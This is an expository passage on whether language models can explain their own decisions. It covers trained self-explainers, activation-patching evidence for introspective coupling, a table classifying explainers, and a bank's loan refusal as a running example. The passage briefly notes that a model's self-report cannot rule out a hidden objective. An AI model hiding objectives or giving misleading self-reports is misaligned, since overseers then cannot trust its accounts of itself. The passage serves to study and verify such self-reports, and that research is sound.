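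One of their controls tested whether the advantage comes from being the same model or just a similar one. They took another copy of the original Qwen3-8B and trained it on the first trained model's current behaviour and the correct explanations of that behaviour. The copy explained the first model correctly only 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the first model explaining itself. It also described its own behaviour better than the first model's, which it had been trained on. A gap of about ten points between near-identical models is better evidence for a specific advantage in explaining oneself than any comparison between Llama and Qwen. But the result covers one narrow task, and the model could achieve it by working out what it would answer without the hint, just as the loan model could report its own verdict.

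Guo and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the model's answers and explanations share a computation. They copied activations between pairs of questions and measured how each patch affected the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the restraint. Some correlation is unavoidable because both tasks require reading the same question, but the difference suggests that coupling made the explanation depend more on the computation that produces the answer. In the addition example, by contrast, the model's account of its method seemed unconnected to the paths that produced 95.

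The coupling also held for new behaviour. Alongside the usual training on hints, the researchers trained a model to answer nonsense questions in a particular way, without giving it any explanations for them. The model then predicted the effect of removing a hint from those questions with 90.5% accuracy. Developers might use such self-reports to notice unintended changes in behaviour that nobody had labelled. But each model in these experiments learned to answer questions about only one type of cue, so we don't yet know whether such a model could give B a full account of his refusal.

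### Where trained reporters belong

Researchers classify these trained explainers in different ways. Barez and colleagues use "introspective" only when the model explains itself. They count a separate model trained on the target's activations as external, but admit that the distinction is less clear when that model began as a copy of the target. Li and colleagues call a trained copy self-explaining in a loose sense.

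A clearer test is which model's behaviour would prove the explanation wrong. If it is the model that gave the explanation, the explanation is a self-explanation. An explainer that describes a frozen original is external, however similar the two models are. The other three distinctions (what is explained, how widely the explanation holds and what access it needs) then depend on the question the explainer answers.

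| Explanation | Who explains? | Decision or process? | One input or all? | Access needed to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: what activates a feature | External | Process | All | White-box, to supply the feature |
| Li and colleagues: effect of a patch | External | Process | One | White-box, to supply the activation |
| Li and colleagues: effect of removing a hint | External | Decision | One | Black-box |
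| *Introspective Coupling*: effect of removing a cue on the current model | Self | Decision | One | Black-box |
| LatentQA: what an activation contains | External | Process | One | White-box |

The last column covers only the access a user needs. Making the explainer requires more access, because someone has to fine-tune a model and the answers about features and patches come from tools that read its internals. The answers about hints and cues come from running the model with and without a sentence, which an outsider can also do.

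A self-explanation may still draw only on evidence available to an outsider. The reports of temperature seem to do this, since another model given the same text did equally well. The patching results suggest that the coupled model's answers are closer to self-explanations that use the model's internals. No such evidence exists for most chatbot replies. Barez and colleagues recommend treating self-reports as hypotheses and testing them by intervention. For example, if a model attributes its answer to a feature, removing that feature should make the answer less likely. They also warn that a model's self-report can't establish that it has no hidden objective.

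The bank could train a copy of its language model to explain refusals and leave the original to make the decisions. The copy would be an external explainer, and the bank would have to check its claims about B against the original. If the bank later let the copy make the decisions too, its explanations would become self-explanations. But the training might have changed some decisions, so the bank would need to run B's form through the copy, with and without low debt, before telling him that low debt would get him the loan.
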